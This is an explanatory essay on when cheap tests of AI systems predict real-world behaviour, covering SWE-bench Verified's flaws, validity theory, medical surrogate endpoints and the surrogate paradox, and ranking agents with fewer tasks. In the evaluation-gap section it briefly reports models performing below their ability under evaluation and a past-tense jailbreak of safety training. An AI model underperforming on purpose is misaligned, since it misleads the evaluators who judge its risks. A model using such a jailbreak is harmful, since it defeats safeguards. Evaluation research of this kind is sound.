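# Cheap Tests of AI Systems: When They Predict Real Behaviour and How to Check Them

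## What is a cheap proxy, and what is it asked to show?

A proxy is a cheap measurement that people use in place of a more expensive one they actually care about. Exam questions serve as a proxy for medical help, and a simulated customer for a real one. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely quoted proxies, is a software engineering benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. It contains 500 problems that users reported and programmers fixed in twelve open-source Python projects. A language model receives a project's code from before the fix, along with the text of the report (the "issue"), and edits the code. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some failed before the original fix and should now pass, and others passed before it and should still pass. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes. GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model,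 has a score of 59.9% on one public leaderboard, according to the *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs such tests.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examines whether a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench can resolve 60% of real open-source issues. The score is the proxy. The target is the behaviour or outcome in real use that a proxy is meant to stand for, which here means issues resolved well enough for the project to adopt the fix. The proxy has at least one omitted mechanism, a process that shapes the target but is absent from the proxy. One such mechanism is review by a project maintainer, who decides whether to accept each proposed change. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Other omissions can make the score understate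 the target. For example, a human developer can revise a change after objections and try again, but the models in METR's sample had one attempt.

### Why people use proxies

The most obvious reason is speed. Epoch AI ran all 500 tasks in 62 to 73 minutes on a single cloud machine with 32 processor cores, or about eight seconds a task. An earlier team had needed several days for 300 similar tasks. Epoch AI also published a frozen copy of the software environment for each task, which makes runs repeatable. Someone who rebuilds those environments from scratch may get newer versions of the supporting software, or find that an old version is no longer available, so a changed score could come from the environment instead of the model.

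Some targets cannot be measured before release, such as how millions of people will use a system they do not yet have. Others are too dangerous to measure directly. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, points out that a direct test for some dangerous capabilities might require prompting a model to carry out parts of weapons development. Testers therefore measure the relevant knowledge and skills and infer from them whether the model has the capability.

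Companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on these inferences. In her talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, the evaluation researcher Anka Reuel said that the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a model poses "systemic risk", a status that brings heavier legal duties.

### Five kinds of claim

A score describes how a system did on the tasks in the set. People use it to support at least five kinds of claim about the world beyond those tasks, given here roughly in order of increasing demands on the test.

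The weakest claim is about rank, meaning which of two systems is better. If a test passes exactly twice as many code changes as maintainers would accept, two models that score 60% and 40% have true acceptance rates of 30% and 20%. The test greatly overstates both rates but still ranks the models correctly. METR says explicitly that it does not advise against comparing models by benchmark. The ranking can be wrong when the test distorts one system's score more than the other's. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% when its developer changed the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools for finding and editing files. A gap of a few points between two models in different scaffolds is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

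A proxy may next be asked to show direction, meaning whether a behaviour will rise or fall after a change to the system. The test must then be sensitive to that behaviour, and a good general benchmark may not be. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the originals.

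A claim about how often a behaviour will occur also requires the test to contain situations in the proportions in which they arise in use. The overall rate is an average of the rates for each kind of situation, weighted by how common each kind is. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that only 45 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 9%, would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. A model that fixes 65% of the shorter tasks and 10% of the longer ones would score about 60% (0.91 × 65% + 0.09 × 10%). In a workplace where half the tasks take over an hour, the same model would succeed 37.5% of the time.

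To read a score of 60% as "resolves 60% of real issues" is to make a claim about level, or how well a system does in absolute terms. This claim too requires the right mix of tasks, and it also requires the test's pass mark to match the standard people apply in use. Automated tests check whether code runs as intended, but not whether it is readable or follows the project's conventions, which maintainers also care about.

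The strongest claim is about the system's effect on the people who use it. That effect is the difference between what happens with the system and what would have happened without it, and a test of the model alone does not include that comparison. METR made the comparison with AI tools from early 2025 and found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. Bengio and colleagues give the slowdown as 19% on complex coding tasks. At the time, the best models could complete 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Both results can be true because a model can fix many small, well-described bugs alone and still slow an expert down on other kinds of work.

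The ordering is only rough, since it may take a better test to separate two nearly equal models than to establish that one of them can fix more than a tenth of simple bugs. But it explains how two people can disagree about whether a benchmark is "good" and both be right, if one wants a ranking and the other a forecast.

### Construct validity and predictive validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can directly observe a trait such as personality. They developed the idea of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Reuel's example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it listed a GPQA score of 87% as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning". Reuel doubts that the label fits, since the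 questions cover only three subjects and a model may pick the right option without much reasoning. She adds that one reader might take the score to mean that Claude can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high-school homework. The inference about homework seems much safer.

Predictive validity is the degree to which scores on a test predict results measured elsewhere or later. It can fail, as it did for a hospital warning system sold by Epic, a maker of medical-records software. The system's model forecasts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and did well in internal validation. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of patients. The paper collects 28 cases in which systems did well on tests but were not very useful. Because the collection includes only failures,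 it cannot show how common they are, but it does show that the problem extends well beyond language models.

An expert can find flaws in a test's construct validity by reading the questions, but checking its predictive validity requires measuring the target. A set of school arithmetic problems could measure school arithmetic perfectly and still predict little about how useful a model would be to an accountant.

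In both cases, a test's validity depends on the inference drawn from it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) follows a tradition in educational testing that treats validity as a property of the inference. It writes this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. In its four-step procedure, the researcher states the intended inference, lists the assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against those assumptions, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

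Even the most modest inference, from the tasks in the set to new tasks of the same sort, needs assumptions. For a model f and n test items, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, the benchmark gives an average error, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ scores a single answer. The researcher wants the expected error, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], over the whole population of such items. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for inferring the expected error from the average: the model must be independent of the test items, so that it has not trained on them; the items must be independent draws from a single population; and there must be enough of them. The third condition is the easiest to meet. With 500 tasks and a score of 60%, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level.

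SWE-bench Verified is weaker on the other two. Nearly half of its tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and its makers kept only clearly described issues. In June 2025 Brand and Denain therefore made a narrower claim, that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects by themselves. They also warned that models had probably seen the issues in training.

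OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company got models from three developers, itself included, to recite details of the original fixes or problem texts. OpenAI also had engineers audit 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that require a function name not given in the issue. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, compared with the 5–10% that Brand and Denain had estimated. Faulty tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so a score of 60% could be too high or too low. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken.

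### A review of 445 benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified has had far more scrutiny than most benchmarks. The best source on ordinary practice is *Measuring what Matters*, a systematic review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing and narrowed them using keywords and a language model. From the remainder, 29 expert reviewers kept 445 papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each paper, recording the phenomenon the benchmark was supposed to measure, the task that represented it, the metric that scored the task, and the claims the paper based on the results. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is giving short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact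 match with the right answer.

| What the reviewers recorded | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Definition is contested (among those that give one) | 47.8% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Uses only artificial tasks | 28.5% |
| Takes tasks solely from whatever data was at hand | 12.3% |
| Scores at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
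| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

The last row matters most for anyone who wants to use a benchmark as a proxy. More than two-thirds of the papers offered no comparison with anything closer to real use, and without one a reader has little basis for a claim about frequency or level. The figures are imprecise, since two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers reached only moderate agreement (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. It covers only what papers reported, so a benchmark may still predict well even if its makers never argued for its validity.

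Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the phenomenon, including its parts.
2. Keep unrelated skills, such as obeying a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range.
4. Acknowledge the limits of any reused data.
5. Check for contamination, meaning test items in the training data, and hold some items back.
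6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the chain from phenomenon to task to claim.

They apply the list to GSM8K and judge the benchmark generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but they find three problems. Scores drop significantly on new questions of the same type, probably because of contamination. The original GSM8K paper does not analyze the models' errors. The benchmark's makers also did not fully justify treating success on math problems as evidence of logical reasoning.

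### The gap between testing and use

Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they consider risk. They describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in pre-release tests "does not reliably predict" how useful or risky it will be in practice. They give three reasons. First, many benchmarks do not accurately measure the capability they are named after. Second, models that score well can still behave badly in use. In a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Third, no set of tests covers everything users will try. For example, researchers got past the safety training of some models by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

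The report draws on work published before December 2025 and does not quantify the gap. "Does not reliably predict" is also a weaker claim than "does not predict", because it allows that some tests do. Tests seem to err in different directions on usefulness and danger. They often overstate how useful a system will be, because they leave out the complications of real work. They can understate how dangerous it is, because testers may not find the prompt that draws out a harmful ability, and because models in some experiments have performed below their ability when under evaluation. A company that buys an overrated coding assistant will probably notice within weeks, whereas a dangerous ability that testers missed may go unnoticed until somebody uses it.

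## How can leaving something out reverse a conclusion?

A proxy that leaves something out will usually give a score that is too high or too low, and people who know about the omission can allow for it. An omission is more serious when it reverses the conclusion, so that the option with the better score gives the worse result in practice. This can happen even if every question in the test is fair and every answer key is correct.

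### A missing stage

In an invented example, a health chatbot helps someone only if it gives a correct answer and the person acts on it. The old version answers 80% of questions correctly, and 60% of the people who get a correct answer follow it, so the success rate is 48% (0.80 × 0.60). A new version answers 90% correctly, but its answers are longer and more hedged, and only 50% of people follow the correct ones. The success rate falls to 45%, but an exam that counts only correct answers would show a ten-point improvement.

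The new version is better only if follow-through stays above 53.3% (0.48 ÷ 0.90). Going from 80% to 90% offsets a relative fall in follow-through of up to about a ninth.

The example treats wrong answers as harmless, but they are harmful if people follow them too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two candidate answers to a set of low-confidence questions. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% when it was wrong. Because participants were only slightly selective, making a model more persuasive could increase both the benefit from its right answers and the harm from its wrong ones.

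People may also make mistakes when they combine the AI's answer with what they already know. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a worker who has some of the same evidence as the AI but treats the two sources as independent, and so counts the shared evidence twice. In this model, a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. If the worker combined the evidence correctly, the team would always do at least as well as either member alone. The loss therefore comes from how the worker combines the evidence, and a test of the AI alone leaves that step out.

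### A different mix of tasks

An invented model A succeeds on 95% of routine tasks and 40% of hard ones. On a test that is nine-tenths routine it scores 89.5%, and on work split evenly between routine and hard tasks it succeeds 67.5% of the time. As with the short and long tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the mix changes the level, here by 22 points. A second invented model shows that it can also change the rank:

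| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 95% | 90% |
| Hard tasks | 40% | 60% |
| Test (90% routine) | 89.5% | 87% |
| Work (50% routine) | 67.5% | 75% |

Model A ranks higher on the test but lower in actual work. The ranking reverses where routine tasks make up 80% of the total.

Almost every headline score involves a choice of this kind. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* that a plain average implicitly treats every test item as equally valuable. Changing the weights usually has a moderate effect. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that when a benchmark's composition changed, a model's accuracy varied over an average range of 3.4 percentage points in English and 5.0 in Korean. Such shifts could reverse the order of particular pairs of models even when the overall ranking stayed largely the same, so a two-point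 lead is much less secure than a twenty-point lead.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, proved a limit on how far the mix can mislead. They place every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and show that

|gap on the test − gap in use| ≤ L × W

The "gap" is the difference between two models' average scores. W is the average distance questions would have to move along the difficulty scale for the test's mix to match the mix in use, and L is the fastest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. If W is 0.1 and L is 0.5 (invented values), the difficulty mix can distort the gap by at most five points, so it cannot reverse a six-point lead on the test. Sun and colleagues found that 10 of 25 popular benchmarks were at least 0.1 away from an even spread of difficulty. An even spread is only a neutral reference, and few workplaces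 will have one, so we can't tell from this count how many rankings are wrong. The limit covers only differences in difficulty, and two equally hard sets of tasks can still favour different models.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Joshua Gans (2026), an economist at the University of Toronto, models what this unevenness means for someone deciding whether to adopt an AI system. "Jagged" means that a system can be excellent on one task and confidently wrong on another that looks similar. Gans represents tasks as points along a line. The AI has the right answer at some scattered points and estimates the answers in between, with the largest errors in the middle of long gaps. Users do not know where the gaps are.

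His example is a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where the longer spans are more dangerous. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But short spans make up only 20% of the distance a walker covers and long ones 80%, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Statisticians call this difference between the averages the inspection paradox. A walker who can tolerate an average of 6 metres would accept the bridge based on the engineer's figure, but should refuse it because the average over the walk is higher.

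In the full model, the known points fall at random with density λ. The average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ, because long gaps contain more tasks. The expected squared error in a gap of length X is X/6, so a user's expected error is 1/(3λ), twice the error in a gap of average length. Someone who cannot tell good regions from bad ones should adopt the system only if their tolerance for error, q, is at least 1/(3λ). Doubling λ halves the error, but a user's expected error is still twice that of an average gap, which may help explain why surprising failures persist as benchmark scores improve. A user who can see where the AI is reliable benefits even when q is lower, by using it only there.

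The factor of two depends on the random scatter and on comparing the user's experience with an average that counts each gap once. Real benchmarks do not sample gaps that way. The current version of the paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), gives a more general condition, which is that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most-used tasks are the ones the system handles worst. If category k makes up a share uₖ of the work and bₖ of the benchmark, and the system's error rate there is eₖ, then the error rate in use exceeds the benchmark's by Σ(uₖ − bₖ)eₖ. For model A that is 0.4 × 60% − 0.4 × 5%, or 22 points. The sum can also be negative, as when a firm gives the AI only routine tasks and sees a lower error rate than the benchmark's.

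Gans advises providers to report performance by task category, so that each organisation can reweight the scores for its own work. This seems clearly right, and it takes little extra work because the developer already has the results for each item. It works less well when a category is small. On the 45 longer tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for example, a score of 40% would be uncertain by about 14 points either way. An organisation that does not know its own mix of tasks could instead derive the weights from users' preferences. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, used comparisons between models to reweight benchmark items, and in most cases the new weights successfully ranked models left out of the reweighting. Neither method helps with a process that no category covers, such as whether people act on the answers.

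### A path that bypasses the proxy

Medicine has the longest experience with proxies that fail in this way. Clinical trials can be shorter and smaller if they measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, in place of the outcome patients care about, such as survival. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict definition, under which a valid test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true endpoint.

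To make this usable, Prentice turned it into a condition on data. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate measurements, learning which treatment the patient received should add nothing to a prediction of the true outcome. For a single measurement, with Y the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, the condition is

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S), also written Y ⊥ Z | S

Prentice stated this condition for rates of death or disease over time, given the whole history of the surrogate. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome, so P(Y | S) must differ from P(Y).

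The condition rules out treatments that affect survival through "pathways that bypass" the surrogate. Tumour shrinkage, for instance, fails as a surrogate for survival if one of the drugs has life-threatening side effects. The condition also means that no measurement is a valid surrogate for every comparison of treatments. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which might work for comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure but probably not two that lower cholesterol. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) applies this lesson to AI, arguing that even a well-designed benchmark cannot close certain gaps between evaluation and use.

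The best-known failure is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, and the trial tested whether suppression would save lives. According to Veeva's registry page, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an earlier pilot enrolled 500 patients, too few to detect an effect on mortality. The main trial was randomised and double-blind, and began enrolling in June 1987.

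Patients were eligible if they had at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. In an initial phase they took one or more of three drugs while doctors checked the effect with a portable heart monitor. *Preliminary report* (1989), the trial's first publication of results, counts 2,309 patients who entered this phase and 1,727 (75%) whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. Only those 1,727 went on to receive, at random, either the active drug or a placebo. The drugs had therefore already succeeded on the proxy in every patient in the comparison. After an average of ten months, the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, were as follows:

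| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from all causes | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

Patients on the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count in NEJM Journal Watch (1991) was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. More strikingly, the drugs increased deaths from the kind of event they were supposed to prevent (second row of the table). How they did so was still unknown when the investigators published their fuller analysis.

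*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a later review, argues that doctors went too far in applying the finding to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. A proxy's failure, like its success, is evidence about the treatments and patients studied.

*Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists several similar failures, including fluoride treatment for osteoporosis, which increased bone density but also the number of fractures. But *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes survival without a relapse as a good surrogate for overall survival in trials of additional treatment for colon cancer, gastric cancer and melanoma. For most advanced solid tumours, however, neither tumour response nor the time before the disease progresses has proved an acceptable surrogate.

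### The surrogate paradox

The arrhythmia trial is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves a proxy that is positively linked to the target, but makes the target worse. The easiest cause to understand is a path that bypasses the proxy, which statisticians call a direct effect. In an invented example, a new coding model passes more tests but writes much longer patches. Out of every 100 patches, maintainers accept six more because the code now works and reject ten more because they find it unreadable. The number accepted therefore falls by four, even though maintainers are still more likely to accept patches that pass the tests than patches that fail.

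Confounding can produce the same result with no bypassing path. Here some third factor affects both the proxy and the target. Take 200 invented customer-service conversations, half about easy problems and half about hard ones:

| | Short conversations | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 81 of 90 resolved | 10 of 10 resolved |
| Hard problems | 3 of 10 resolved | 45 of 90 resolved |
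| All problems | 84% resolved | 55% resolved |

Cutting a conversation short lowers the chance of a solution for both easy and hard problems. Short conversations have a much higher resolution rate overall only because easy problems tend to need less conversation. If an update made every conversation short and the resolution rates in the first column held, the overall rate would drop from 69.5% to 60%.

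Improving a proxy that helps on average may also fail to improve the outcome, because the proxy may improve mainly for people to whom it makes no difference. Suppose an update gives more detailed answers to 60 experts, who would solve their problems either way, and less detailed answers to 40 beginners, who need the detail. Detail helps on average, and the update raises average detail, but fewer people succeed.

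A strong correlation between proxy and target across users does not rule out any of these cases. Prentice's condition is also not enough for someone choosing among many product changes. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, proves that a proxy can account for a change's effect on individual users even when effects on the proxy do not predict effects on the target across a whole class of changes, and that the reverse is also possible. The proxy could fully explain the effect of each change and still be useless for prediction if its relationship to the target differed from one change to the next. Conversely, a proxy and a target that always move together may do so for a shared reason, without the first causing the second. A company that wants to release updates on test scores alone needs evidence that effects on the proxy predict effects on the target,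 which means past updates for which it measured both.

Even then, the next update may be different. Trials that rely on a surrogate commonly assume that the surrogate rises with the true outcome, that the treatment does no harm apart from its effect on the surrogate, and that it does not worsen the surrogate. *Group Sequential Testing of a Treatment Effect Using a Surrogate Marker* (2024) notes that a new study that does not measure the true outcome can check only the last of these. The other two have to carry over from earlier studies. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) and *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) both address the risk that they do not, and the latter cautions that existing methods for estimating this risk also rely on strong modelling assumptions. A benchmark score for a newly trained model has a similar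 limitation, because the evidence linking the score to real use comes from older models.

### When an omission does no harm

Every test omits something, but most omissions do not reverse the conclusion. An omission is harmless if its effect is small compared with the difference the test found. An evaluator can check this by calculating how large the missing effect would have to be to overturn the conclusion, then finding out whether it is anywhere near that large. For the health chatbot, the break-even point was a fall in follow-through from 60% to 53.3%. Reliably detecting a fall of that size would take about 860 people per version who had received a correct answer, a modest study for a widely used product. The study is unnecessary if follow-through could plausibly change by only a percentage point or two. The calculation should cover the whole task, because losses that are negligible in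 one reply can build up over many steps.

Leaving out even a large factor may not change the ranking if that factor is the same for all the systems compared. If follow-through is 60% for both chatbots, the better one still leads by 54% to 48%. Schultzberg makes a similar point about automated graders. A grader that is equally accurate on both versions only rescales the difference between them, but one that is more accurate on one version can reverse it. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. Two systems whose answers are good 60% and 50% of the time would score 62% and 55%. If the second system writes so fluently that the grader accepts 40% of its bad answers, its score rises to 65%, above the first system's 62%.

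Evaluators can check whether the omission affects systems equally by measuring the missing stage directly for the two systems that differ most in style, length or design, using the same tasks and hiding which system is which. If follow-through or grading errors differ between the two, the omission does not cancel out. Systems that match on these measures are also less likely to keep matching once developers train or select models on the proxy, because this can favour whatever the grader wrongly accepts.

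Other omissions affect systems differently and shift their results without changing their order. To see whether a different mix of tasks would change the order, the reader can compare the systems category by category. If one is better in every category, it stays ahead under any mix, provided that both systems face the same mix. This condition matters when companies look at their own records, because a firm that sends its hardest cases to its best model may find that this model has the lowest success rate. If each system is better in some categories, the reader can calculate the mix at which the order flips and compare it with their own work. For models A and B, that mix is 80% routine tasks. For other omissions, such as review by a maintainer, the reader can put a few systems through both the test and the real process and see whether any change places, starting with those whose scores are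 closest.

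## When does a cheap test predict a costlier one well?

Researchers have put dozens of AI systems through both a cheap test and a costlier one. In many of these comparisons, the cheap test ranked the systems in almost the same order as the costlier test, but was often much worse at predicting their scores on it. A good ranking is enough for many decisions, such as when a company chooses between two models or a developer chooses which of two sets of training data will produce the better model.

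### Rank and level

Suppose three systems score 60, 50 and 40 on a cheap test, and in real use they succeed 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The test ranks them correctly, but each score is 30 points higher than the real success rate.

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures agreement about order. It replaces each score with its rank. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. Here every d is 0, so ρ is 1. If the cheap test had swapped the top two systems, ρ would be 0.5. A related measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a τ of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are right.

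R² measures agreement about level:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a system's true result, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average true result. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting the average for every system, and negative for anything worse. Using the three proxy scores directly as predictions gives an R² of 1 − 2700/200, or −12.5.

Subtracting 30 from each score would raise R² to 1, but finding that correction requires measuring the target. The correction must also hold for the next system. A fourth system that scores 70 on the proxy and succeeds 32% of the time would still rank first, as the proxy predicts, but the corrected forecast of 40% would be 8 points too high. This is usually how a proxy can still rank systems correctly after a change makes its forecasts of their success rates inaccurate. Anyone who needs to know how often something will happen, such as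 a company forecasting a new model's behaviour from replayed conversations, needs accurate rates too.

### Running fewer tasks

Agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, are expensive to test. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) says it typically costs about $800 to run one agent through a set of agent benchmarks, and asks how many of the tasks are necessary. The proxy is an agent's score on some of a benchmark's tasks, and the target is its score on all of them. The study covers eight benchmarks in areas such as coding, web navigation and customer service.

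Ndzomga's preferred strategy keeps only tasks that agents solved in 30–70% of earlier attempts. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the information the result gives about the agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p). This value is 0.25 for an even chance, 0.09 for a 90% chance, and zero for a task that every agent passes or every agent fails. The study compared this filter with five alternatives that used the same number of tasks: the hardest tasks, the easiest, a random sample, an even spread over difficulty levels, and a "greedy" method that repeatedly adds whichever task most improves predictions for past agents.

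Ndzomga tested the strategies by using some agents to choose tasks and fit a formula for the full score, then predicting the results of the other agents. Each cell below gives the result for the best strategy on each benchmark, then the average over all strategies. The average is a useful check because nobody would know the best strategy in advance.

| Agents held back | Spearman's ρ | R² |
|---|---|---|
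| One at a time | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.90 / 0.74 |
| One at a time, all on the same scaffold | 0.96 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.65 |
| Each new agent, predicted from earlier ones | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.71 / 0.52 |
| All agents on one scaffold | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.50 |
| A random fifth | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.54 / 0.46 |

The mid-range filter removed 44–70% of the tasks on seven of the benchmarks, and its average rank correlation on each ranged from 0.90 to 0.98. Random samples did nearly as well on some benchmarks, but an unlucky draw could lower the correlation to 0.54. The hardest tasks were by far the worst choice, with an average correlation of 0.64, because a task that every agent fails doesn't help rank them. The filter failed on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark where only four of 65 tasks were in the middle range.

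Some of this agreement arises only because the chosen tasks also count towards the full score. Even if results on different tasks were unrelated and equally variable, scores on half the tasks would correlate at about 0.71 with scores on all of them. The filter does much better than 0.71, but that is a fairer baseline than zero.

Predicted scores were less accurate because the formula was derived from other agents. A new scaffold might let a model retry failed commands, which helps on some tasks more than others and so changes how scores on the chosen tasks relate to scores on the rest. As with other omissions, the ranking holds if the effect is similar for most agents or small compared with the gaps between them. R² also falls when agents are close in ability, because the same errors are then larger relative to the spread in scores. This may partly explain the lowest figure in the table,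 since a random fifth of the smallest benchmark's 13 agents is only two or three.

Ndzomga recommends running five to ten agents on every task, then running new agents on only the mid-range tasks. The operator should repeat the full test from time to time, especially after a large jump in ability, because tasks that used to separate agents may become easy for all of them.

### What more tasks cannot fix

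In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) asked what a leaderboard would gain from more tasks. Their main data are about 30,000 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, taken from the public leaderboard that also supplied seven of Ndzomga's eight benchmarks. They estimated reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. A value near 1 means that repeating the evaluation under new conditions would give much the same ranking.

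The answer depended on what the leaderboard was ranking. For complete systems, meaning a model together with its scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. For the underlying models it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, because some models do well in one scaffold and badly in another. The formula for models is

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t × s)]

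where each V is an amount of variation, t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. V(model × scaffold), for instance, is large when the order of the models depends heavily on the scaffold. Adding tasks shrinks every term that has t below the line but leaves the scaffold term alone. If V(model) and V(model × scaffold) were both 1 and a benchmark used two scaffolds, reliability could never exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, with any number of tasks. Two more scaffolds would raise the limit to 0.8.

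In the real data, adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. On the web-navigation benchmark Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks helped much more, raising the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Using about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of roughly 0.71 and cost about $8,000, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. Hardy and colleagues compared their adjusted estimates of model ability with results on four benchmarks they had left out. The estimates matched those benchmarks on the order of about 89% of model pairs, compared with 73% for a plain average of scores. Each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models.

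Ndzomga's short tests preserve rankings of complete agents, the kind of ranking that Hardy and colleagues found reliable. Someone buying a finished coding assistant can use such a ranking, but a firm that plans to put the model into its own scaffold should be much more careful. Both studies found performance levels harder to establish than ranks. Neither compared its rankings with anything outside benchmarks, and a highly repeatable ranking may still differ from the one that maintainers or customers would give.

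### The argument from a general ability

A more ambitious use of cheap tests is to predict results on entirely different tests. This should work if one underlying ability drives performance on most tasks, because any test that measures that ability well would then predict results on the others.

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Factor analysis, which tries to explain many correlations with a few hidden quantities, usually finds one large factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

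Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested how well scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others, using 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps. Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the average of the other eleven. This average explained 77% of the variation, and using several factors instead raised the figure only to 81%. Hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a harder test, since the other three always helped to predict the hidden one.

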